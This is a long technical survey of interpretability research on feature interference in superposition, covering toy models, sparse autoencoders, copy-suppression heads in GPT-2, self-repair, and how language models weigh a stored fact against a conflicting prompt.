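Nobody has the true list of a language model's features, so it is hard to prove that one feature lowers another by accident. Toy models avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the features. If the network's only task is to store and recover them, any effect of one feature on another comes from how the network stores them. Much of the theory of interference starts from such a network, which Elhage and colleagues trained for *Toy Models of Superposition*.

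### Why the directions have to overlap

The network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, and learns to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, which is how much one unit of feature j adds to the reading of feature i. The bias b shifts each reading before the ReLU. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighting errors on important features more heavily.

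With n no larger than m, every feature can have a dimension to itself. With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and Shi and colleagues give the minimum. For n directions of length one, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least

n(n − m)/m

The proof uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which sum to n because every diagonal entry is 1. At most m of them are nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal. That minimum is n²/m, and subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − m)/m for the off-diagonal entries.

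The network can also avoid overlap by dropping features, and whether it does depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained it on five features of varying importance, with two dimensions to store them. When the features were usually active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

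### The pentagon

When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The squared overlaps add up to 7.5, counting each pair twice, which is the minimum for five directions in two dimensions.

Number the features 1 to 5 around the circle, give each direction length one, and leave out the bias for now. The network then produces these readings:

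| Features present, each at 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features strengthen each other's readings. When features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, are both present, each reduces the other's reading to 0.191. Feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.618 even though it is absent.

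Later layers cannot correct this, because directions 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along direction 2. The compressed vector h is therefore the same as if feature 2 alone were present at 0.618. Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If all three features are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the result is the same as for an input with no active features.

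### How sparsity and a negative bias keep this rare

This kind of collision happens only when at least two features are present at once. If each of the five is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is present on 1%, that falls to 0.1%.

When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the readings of −0.809, leaving an error of 0.309 on each neighbour. A negative bias can remove that too. If the directions have length 1.2 instead of 1 and the bias is −0.447, a lone feature at full strength reads 1 and the other four read 0. Elhage and colleagues found slightly negative biases and directions longer than 1 in their trained pentagons.

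However, the bias reduces the output for a lone feature at 0.5 to only 0.28. It also makes the collision worse. When features 1 and 3 are active together, their outputs are now both 0, while the output for the absent feature 2 is still 0.447. The bias therefore makes the network more accurate on common inputs but less accurate on rare ones.

Shi and colleagues work out when this trade is worthwhile, using two features stored in one dimension with opposite signs. If both are present, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. When each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, its expected error is fifty times smaller.

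The same example shows that a poor score from a linear probe, a linear readout trained to detect a concept in a model's activations, doesn't prove that interference has destroyed a feature. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, but with it the explained share approaches 100% as they become rarer.

Sparsity also favours negative overlaps over positive ones. For a lone feature i at full strength, the error it causes on feature j is

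ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two directions. A negative overlap costs nothing here as long as the bias isn't positive, while a positive overlap has to be offset by a negative bias. Training on sparse data therefore produces many negative weights between features, even though the task never calls for one feature to inhibit another.

### Many dimensions instead of two

Any two features in a wide layer are likely to overlap less than the pentagon suggests. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.7 in two dimensions, 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, and 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer has room for a very large number of features.

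Small overlaps between features can add up. If k features are active at 1 in random directions in an m-dimensional space, the cross-talk on the reading of any other feature is typically about √(k/m). For 40 features, that is 0.23 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 10,000. In 768 dimensions, removing any one of the 40 would change the reading by only about 0.036, so a researcher who ablates features one at a time could easily miss the interference. One feature can noticeably weaken another through overlap alone only if it is unusually strong or if the two directions are much closer to parallel or opposite than random directions usually are.

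The width needed to read features depends more on how many are active at once than on how many are stored. According to Shi and colleagues, a fixed linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k², but only logarithmically with the dictionary's size. A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input can work with a width roughly proportional to k. A transformer layer reads the residual stream in a single step, with a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so the second result is a poor guide to what the next layer can recover.

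### Interference weights

Olah and colleagues use the same network to study connections between features. They treat it as a very simple circuit meant to copy each feature from input to output, with WᵀW as the table of connection strengths. Their main example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time, so an input has two active features on average. Copying needs only the 100 diagonal connections. The other 9,900 exist because the features share dimensions. If all 100 directions have length one, the minimum given by Shi and colleagues implies that these unwanted connections have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

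Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights and define them in two ways. The first definition is the network's actual weights minus the ideal weights it would have if its features weren't compressed. The second is the deletion test.

The definitions of interference can disagree. Suppose a connection should have a weight of 1, but compression has shrunk it to 0.8. Under the subtraction definition, the difference of −0.2 is interference, while under the deletion definition the whole connection is real because removing it makes the output worse.

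The main example uses a model whose training was stopped early, because the result looked more like the weights of a real language model. With full training, the real connections matched perfectly between two copies trained from different random starts. The interference weights became more regular but still differed between the copies.

Copying is an easy case because the real connections are also the largest. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where the intended connections between features are random and vary in strength. In this network, real and accidental weights overlap in size, as they do for the base64 feature. In their largest dictionaries, which have tens of millions of features, the deletion test would have to cover more than a hundred trillion pairs.

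The most important result for claims about suppression comes from an appendix experiment with two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two random features from one set and none from the other, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some of the weights between sets were very large and negative. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same tendency in 2022 with four features, where features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

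A negative weight between two features, even a very large one, does not prove that the network learned to suppress one with the other. Suppose a network has learned only to copy its inputs, and one set of its features describes contracts while another describes recipes. The network stores the two sets in opposite directions because this is an efficient way to represent features that never occur together. The result is strong negative weights from "termination clause" to "teaspoon", which a researcher could mistake for a learned mechanism that inhibits cooking concepts while the network reads legal text.

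Steering, the usual follow-up experiment, can make the mistake worse. If the researcher increases the "teaspoon" feature while the network is processing a contract, the reading for "termination clause" falls. This effect of the weights is real, but it never occurs on the training data.

The deletion test helps, but its result isn't always clear, because an accidental weight can still be slightly useful. When only one feature is active, deleting a negative weight usually changes nothing, because the reading is already zero. When two are active, the negative weight may be cancelling a positive overlap from the other active feature, so deleting it would make the output worse.

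Olah and colleagues stress that their note is very preliminary. Their claim that negative weights can arise without a need for inhibition requires less trust than the rest, because one clear example is enough to show it. They don't measure how many of a language model's negative weights arose this way.

### Features that occur together

Most of these examples assume that features occur independently, which is rarely true of text. Elhage and colleagues found that their network tended to store correlated features at right angles. When it had too few dimensions for that, it placed them side by side, and with even fewer it merged them into one.

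Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the same kind of network on passages from Wikipedia, with one feature for each of 10,000 common words, set to 1 if the word appeared in the passage. The features are known exactly, as in a toy model, but their correlations come from real text.

In this network, much of the interference was helpful. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raises the network's output for "Christmas", which helps because the two words tend to appear together. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. "Beatles" is a more extreme case. When it is the only word in the input, the network hardly recovers it. In 81% of the test passages that contain it, the other words improve its reconstruction. In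 similar passages without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU keep its output low.

Whether related features support or oppose each other also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained a toy network on twelve artificial features with correlations like those of the months, where each feature goes with its neighbours in the cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle and neighbouring features supported each other. With six to ten, the network switched to pairs of opposite directions and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension and the overlap disappeared. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favoured the supportive arrangement.

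These results make it harder to distinguish accidental connections from learned ones. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" comes from a shortage of dimensions, but deleting it would probably make the network's output worse, so the deletion test would classify it as real. Ablations also become harder to interpret. If removing "December" lowers "Christmas", the two may share a direction without a separate circuit connecting them.

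Correlations also make comparing two training runs less informative. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already noted that correlated features tend to be grouped in the same way in different networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures this using ten models per setting, trained from different random starts. It scores how well the overlaps in one model predict those in another, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score was 0.17 to 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 with inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 with correlations across the whole set. Two language models trained on similar text may therefore share many accidental connections, so finding a connection in both doesn't show that it has a function.

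### Measurements in language models

Costa and Tolooshams, in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as

overlap × how often both are active × average product of their activations when both are active

Suppose two features overlap by 0.5 but are both active on only one token in 10,000, while another two overlap by 0.05 and are both active on one token in 100. If the product of the two activations averages 4 when both features are active, the effective interference is 0.0002 for the first pair and 0.002 for the second, which is ten times as much despite a tenth of the overlap. The contract and recipe features never occur together, so their effective interference is zero.

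Costa and Tolooshams measured this in sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features in the dictionary and 40 active at a time. During training, the total overlap between directions rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. The autoencoders were separating features that are active together and letting the others overlap. Large overlaps are therefore a poor guide to which features interfere in practice.

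The remaining interference was substantial relative to the average squared length of the reconstructed activations, which is the sum of each feature's own contribution and a cross-term for every pair of features. In standard autoencoders, which have separate encoder and decoder weights, the cross-terms came to 40–50% of this total, ignoring sign. Their net sum was positive, at about 15–25% of the total, so features reinforced each other more than they cancelled. The encoder had learned to filter out most of the overlap when computing which features were active, as a later layer of the model might also do.

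Costa and Tolooshams warn that these signs do not indicate how the model behaves, or even whether the reconstruction is good. A negative cross-term means only that two contributions point partly in opposite directions. The figures also describe the autoencoder's dictionary, which may differ from the model's own features.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, studied interference closer to the model's output by reducing the overlap between features and checking whether interventions became cleaner. They further trained a 65,536-feature autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap. They then inserted it halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

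Overlap between features was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as the penalty grew, so features did not become perpendicular by themselves. Accuracy on school-level maths problems did not differ significantly between the versions. To test interventions, the researchers picked 12 features for first names and replaced them with other features while the model solved problems. In one example, when they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624. They report that a stronger penalty made it easier to change the name without disturbing the rest of the solution.

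They also derive an upper limit on the average squared error that overlap can cause in the output after an intervention. In simplified form, it is proportional to

(d − 1) × μ × (Kσ² + δ²)

where d is the number of features, μ is their mean squared overlap, K is the number active at once, σ² is the variance of their activations, and δ is the size of the intervention. The δ² term is one more reason to distrust very strong steering, since doubling the intervention quadruples its share of the possible error. The limit may lie far above the actual error, because the derivation assumes that the model reads features with plain dot products and has no ReLU or bias to filter out small amounts of cross-talk.

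The experiment by Miller and colleagues is good evidence that overlap matters when a researcher edits features. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because nobody swaps features then and because the model in the experiment had adapted to an autoencoder that it doesn't normally contain.

Toy models can establish whether interference can make a network lose two features and output a third, and under what conditions. They can't show how often this changes a language model's answer, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later layers may correct the distortion, or it may be too small to change the most likely next word. Measuring the rate would mean collecting wrong answers, deleting only the accidental connections among the features active on each prompt, and counting how many answers become right. None of these studies does that, and it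 would first require a reliable way to tell accidental connections from learned ones in a large model.

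## Experiments on attention heads that suppress a predicted word

The best-documented case of suppression in a real language model comes from GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it while studying how the model performs indirect object identification for *Interpretability in the Wild*. In this task, described earlier, the model has to answer "Mary" and not "John". On 100,000 test sentences, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

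Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect this gap. Three heads, which they call name movers, widen it by attending to the right name and copying it to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer, counting from 0) attend to the same name but lower its logit, and they do this for almost any name. The researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For these two heads, that name was among the five most suppressed tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

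It isn't obvious why training would produce heads that lower the right answer's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model "hedge", reducing its loss when it is wrong. Four other heads in the same circuit, in layers 7 and 8, plainly help by reducing the name movers' attention to "John", the repeated name, which leaves more attention for "Mary". These four heads suppress an attention score, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress a word's logit.

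### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, resolved much of the puzzle by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of sentences about names. They describe its main behaviour in three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text. Here they predict a second "love".
2. Head 10.7, working at the position of "and", attends back to the first "love".
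3. The head writes a vector to the stream that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

The same thing happens after "stopped cocaine and", where earlier layers predict "cocaine" again but the text continues with "alcohol". To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where removing the head hurt the model most. These predictions account for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of the sample, earlier layers ranked a word already in the text among their ten most likely next words, the head attended to that word more than to nearly any other, and the word was among the ten the head suppressed most.

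### Evidence from the weights

A sample of prompts can mislead, so McDougall and colleagues also worked out from the weights what the head would do with each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. They computed two square tables:

effect on logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

attention scores = W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

W_E holds the token embeddings, MLP₀ is the model's first MLP layer, and W_U is the unembedding. W_OV combines the head's value and output maps, and W_QK combines its query and key maps.

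Each column of the first table shows what the head adds to every token's logit when it attends to one particular token. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit, so they should be strongly negative if the head suppresses whatever it attends to. The diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

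The second table shows where the head attends when the stream predicts a given token and nothing else. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the largest score in the row is on the diagonal, so when the stream predicts "love", the head attends most to "love". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, so a head that matches similar vectors might show this pattern without responding to predictions. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the token's own representation in place of its prediction, and the match was much weaker.

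Both tables describe an artificial situation with one token at a time. To measure how much of the head's real behaviour they capture, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. From what the head copies out of each earlier position, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token at that position. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the output from the rest with averages. They then calculated

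effect explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(no head)

where D is the average KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original model's. For "no head", they replaced the head's direct effect on the logits with its average. The reduced head preserves 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserves 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends preserves 95.2%. In the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, the reduced head preserves 88.1%.

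This result is strong because it covers ordinary text rather than a single task. It is less informative about when the head acts, because the reduced head still uses the attention weights from the real run. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot predict exactly when or how strongly the suppression occurs.

### Why suppression can lower the loss

Suppose earlier layers give a copied word a probability of 90%, but it is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

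−0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98

If there is only one other candidate, a head that lowers the copied word's logit by 1.8 reduces the word's probability to 60%, and the average loss falls to 0.67. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 when the copied word is right but falls from 2.30 to 0.92 when it is wrong.

In the sentences about Mary and John, the copied name is almost always right, so the head's suppression only makes the prediction worse, though not by enough to change the model's first choice. On random sequences that repeat, where copying is also right, head 10.7 suppresses the correct continuation more than any other head in GPT-2 small. It seems to apply one general rule, which looks like a mistake on tasks where copying is correct.

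McDougall and colleagues confirm that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most heads make it more so. They don't claim that this is why the head formed. Another possibility is that early heads learn to copy indiscriminately and later heads learn to correct for this.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) supports the clean-up explanation. It follows three models, with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same kind of name task during training. Each model does worse than chance for part of training. At its lowest point, writing the repeated name already hurts performance, and the heads that suppress that name develop later. These heads help on this task because the repeated name is the wrong answer.

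*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy suppression in small networks where the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head. The suppressing head never receives the copying head's output, so it cannot be responding to the copying head's errors. In these networks, it slightly adjusts how strongly the copying head acts.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Later components had changed their output, which made up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

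Copy suppression produces some of this repair automatically. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a negative head, responding to that prediction, subtracts 1. If a researcher removes the name mover, the negative head has nothing to suppress and subtracts 0. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no other component has taken over the name mover's function.

McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest. When name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads subtract less and the backup heads add more.

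It is less clear what triggers the backup heads. Removing the "Mary" direction from the signal they receive changed the behaviour of most of them only slightly, which suggests that most do not respond to the prediction of "Mary".

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

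In the examples studied, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top word, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The share from each depended on the removed layer's depth. When attention layer 23 of 32 was removed, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers lowering the logit less.

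Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text when they removed single heads in several families of models. Besides the rescaling by normalisation layers described earlier, they traced part of it to individual neurons. These neurons lower the score of the word that a head promotes, and lower it less once the head is removed. When they removed one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution on over 40% of the tokens where the head had contributed most. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

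They also found that the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Standing opposition or a response to damage

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that there is a single explanation after all. It studies four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as they judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carry slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these core neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of later neurons and directions, which followed a straight line:

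contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal value, 0 when they carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when they have their value for the opposite verdict. A component with a negative γ is a "counterweight". If its own part is 0.1 and γ is −0.6, it contributes 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 in a normal run and 0.1 when λ is 0. A researcher who compared only those two runs might think the component had started compensating for the lost signal.

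If components switched on in response to damage, their contributions would stay flat until the signal weakened, then rise. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, perhaps because swapping one neuron's signal changes the stream's length less than removing a whole head does.

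There is good evidence that many apparent repairs are opposition that was present all along, but not that all of them are. The 81 components came from a search for weights that raise or lower words about truth and falsity, and the models did only one task. In GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task did not follow the line.

### What self-repair does to ablation

Because of self-repair, ablation can understate a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to have a larger effect than the layer's direct contribution, because removing it should also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the effect was smaller, and the two measures were poorly correlated outside the last layers.

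A component can therefore contribute more to the answer than any other, even though removing it changes almost nothing. To claim that one component outweighed another, a researcher needs their contributions from the unmodified run.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair usually does limited damage to circuit studies. These studies only have to decide whether a component belongs to a circuit, and a few components tend to matter so much more than the rest that they usually stand out even after partial repair. The studies may still misclassify borderline components.

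Suppressors can be harder to find because one can compensate when another is removed. Removing head 10.7 makes head 11.10 suppress the copied word more. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without negative or backup heads, and it reproduced the model's average logit difference about as well as their full circuit did. They found what the simpler circuit was missing only when they removed parts of both the circuit and the model.

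The strength of an ablation also varies in ways the researcher doesn't choose. Suppose a core neuron is at 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Setting it to 3 on the true statement reverses the signal, a λ of −1. Setting it to zero gives a λ of −4, far outside the neuron's normal range. For a pair of statements with a different gap, setting the neuron to zero would give a different λ.

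Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the name task steadily increased the repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, until an abrupt shift.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the detailed work on suppressing heads concerns GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. McDougall and colleagues found heads with the same attention pattern in GPT-2 Medium and weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, have since measured how suppression changes with size. They remove the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result exactly:

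drop in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − backup − rescaling

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), removing ten such heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, backup for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing the same amount, 0.5 logits, from each.

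| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the untouched run, as a share of the logit difference | about 25% | about 5% |
| Repair after losing 0.5 logits | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the final logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

Removing heads that support the right answer slightly improved the answer in the smallest model, but in the largest, most of the damage remained. Repair also declined with size in Meta's OPT models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models favour the right name too strongly, and that suppression corrects this overshoot. The overshoot is absent in the two largest Pythia models. In the four models they followed through training, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, but they didn't manipulate either one, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

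Suppression of a copied name may therefore matter less in larger models, but other kinds of suppression appear in newer ones. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studies Google's Gemma 3 models on prompts where adding a negation should change the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, researchers restored the outputs that five heads had produced without the negation. This shifted the gap between the original and alternative answers by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Restoring only what one of the five heads had read from the answer's tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative slightly less probable. The difference from random heads was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 29.5% against 12.0%.

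According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), attention in the middle layers sometimes handles negation by suppressing the positive answer (for "Europe", it lowers words such as "Europeans"), but more often it builds up a representation of the negated answer. The positive answer then becomes less likely mainly because other answers are promoted, rather than because it is suppressed directly.

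In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a much broader kind of opposition, between whole layers. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tend to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart do not. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the next layer is responding to that output.

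In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't have it, so it can't be the same mechanism as copy suppression. Patrawala and colleagues interpret it as each layer adding candidate features and the next layer removing the unsuitable ones. But a cosine between whole layer outputs doesn't identify those features, and it can't show that the removed ones would have led to a wrong word.

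A negative contribution to a word's logit is also weaker evidence of suppression than it may seem. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the components that push down a losing word with those that push down words that were never in contention. In every model it tests, the push comes from thousands of components and looks much the same for both kinds of word. Removing the eight components most opposed to the losing word raised its logit about as much as the same operation raised its competitor's. Many components will therefore contribute negatively to a word whether or not the model is suppressing it. The evidence that head 10.7 suppresses words is stronger because its weights pick out the particular word the model is about to repeat, and the same two heads turn up again when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored.

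## Experiments that set a stored fact against the prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer with the fact it learned in training ("Apple") or repeat the prompt's word ("Google"). The researchers know both candidates in advance, so they can follow each word's logit through the network and see which components raise or lower it.

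They used CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives, to build 10,000 such prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small gave the prompt's word in 96% of cases. Pythia-6.9B gave the fact more often, about 30% of the time. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the GPT-2 small result, but all the paper's other figures are consistent with the prompt's word winning.

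### The heads that oppose the prompt's word

At the last position, the logits of the prompt's word and the factual word both rise through GPT-2's layers, from below 1 to about 15, and the prompt's word has the higher logit after the fifth layer. The shared rise means little, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Ortu and colleagues looked at the gap between the two logits. They used direct logit attribution to compare how much each layer and head contributed to the prompt's word and to the factual word.

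The first five layers added almost nothing to the gap. After that, attention layers contributed more than MLP layers, mostly through a few heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 that copy the prompt's word. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced the score of the prompt's word, supplying 33% and 37% of all the opposition to it in the network. The same two heads lower the score of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John.

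These two heads favour the fact by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, rather than by looking up "iPhone" and writing "Apple". On average they contributed −1.13 and −1.05 to the logit of the prompt's word, the lowest values of any heads in the model. Their contributions to the fact's logit were below the average for their layers. This pattern fits the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues described in head 10.7.

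When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, a drop of about 350 prompts out of 10,000. The heads matter for those answers, but at their normal strength they rarely determine the outcome.

The heads have a much larger effect when a researcher strengthens them. Ortu and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to the prompt's word by 5, after the softmax so that the other attention weights stayed the same. In GPT-2, changing 2 of 33,264 attention values raised the share of factual answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing 3 of 270,848 raised it from 30% to about 50%.

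Multiplying attention weights by 5 gives good evidence about the direction of the heads' effect, but it is a poor guide to what they do in normal operation because any weight above 0.2 then exceeds 1, which a softmax can never produce.

Models also give the stored fact more often when it and the competing word are more similar in meaning. Ortu and colleagues used a separate model of word meaning to sort the prompts into ten groups by how similar the two words were. In the most similar group, Pythia-6.9B gave the fact almost 45% of the time. Interference might explain part of this effect, though the experiment doesn't test that. If "Apple" and "Google" have overlapping directions, a head that copies "Google" also raises the score for "Apple" a little, which narrows the gap between the two.

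### Heads that promote the stored answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied a similar conflict and reported some heads that favor the stored fact and others that favor the prompt. Each of their prompts states a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for that country's capital. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing each country with other countries' capitals. They let the model write a full sentence and checked which city it contained.

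Pythia-1.4B gave the city named in the prompt 26% of the time and the true capital 43% of the time. It was more likely to give the true capital if the country was common in its training data, and less likely to repeat the prompt's city if that city was common. Among the models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones relied more on memory.

Yu and colleagues then scored each of the model's 384 heads by the difference between its contributions to the two cities' logits. They picked one "memory head", in layer 15, and one "in-context head", in layer 19, and multiplied the output of each by a constant. When they multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's city 86% of the time and the true capital 4%. The frequency of the country and city in the training data no longer made a difference.

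Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that gave the true capital only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention heads alone may not be enough to recover the stored answer, since earlier work locates much factual knowledge in the MLP layers.

The jump to 86% overstates how much the model normally depends on the memory head. Scaling the head by zero would remove it, while scaling it by −0.7 reverses its effect. The result also doesn't show how the head supports the true capital. A head scores well on the difference between "Warsaw" and "London" whether it raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 would count as memory heads by this measure, even though they recall nothing.

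Yu and colleagues also decomposed the memory head's weights into their main output directions and found that many correspond to geographical words. A head that recalls places and one that suppresses them could both produce this result, because the decomposition doesn't determine the sign of each direction. Their experiments are compatible with two heads promoting competing answers, but they don't rule out suppression.

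The memory head's role was also narrow. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave both the true answer and the prompt's answer less often, and other answers more often.

### Recall as a sum of votes

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, give the clearest example of votes that simply add up. They study recall without a false statement in the prompt, mostly in Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they split the contribution to a word's logit into a part from "The Colosseum" and a part from "is in the country of". They find four kinds of contribution:

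- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise many words of the right type, such as "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the last position raise many words of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

A head counts as a subject head if its contribution from the subject is on average more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. Subject heads often raise words that don't answer the question, such as "basketball" for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads don't seem to depend on the subject, since patching the strongest ones did not make the model's answers worse on average.

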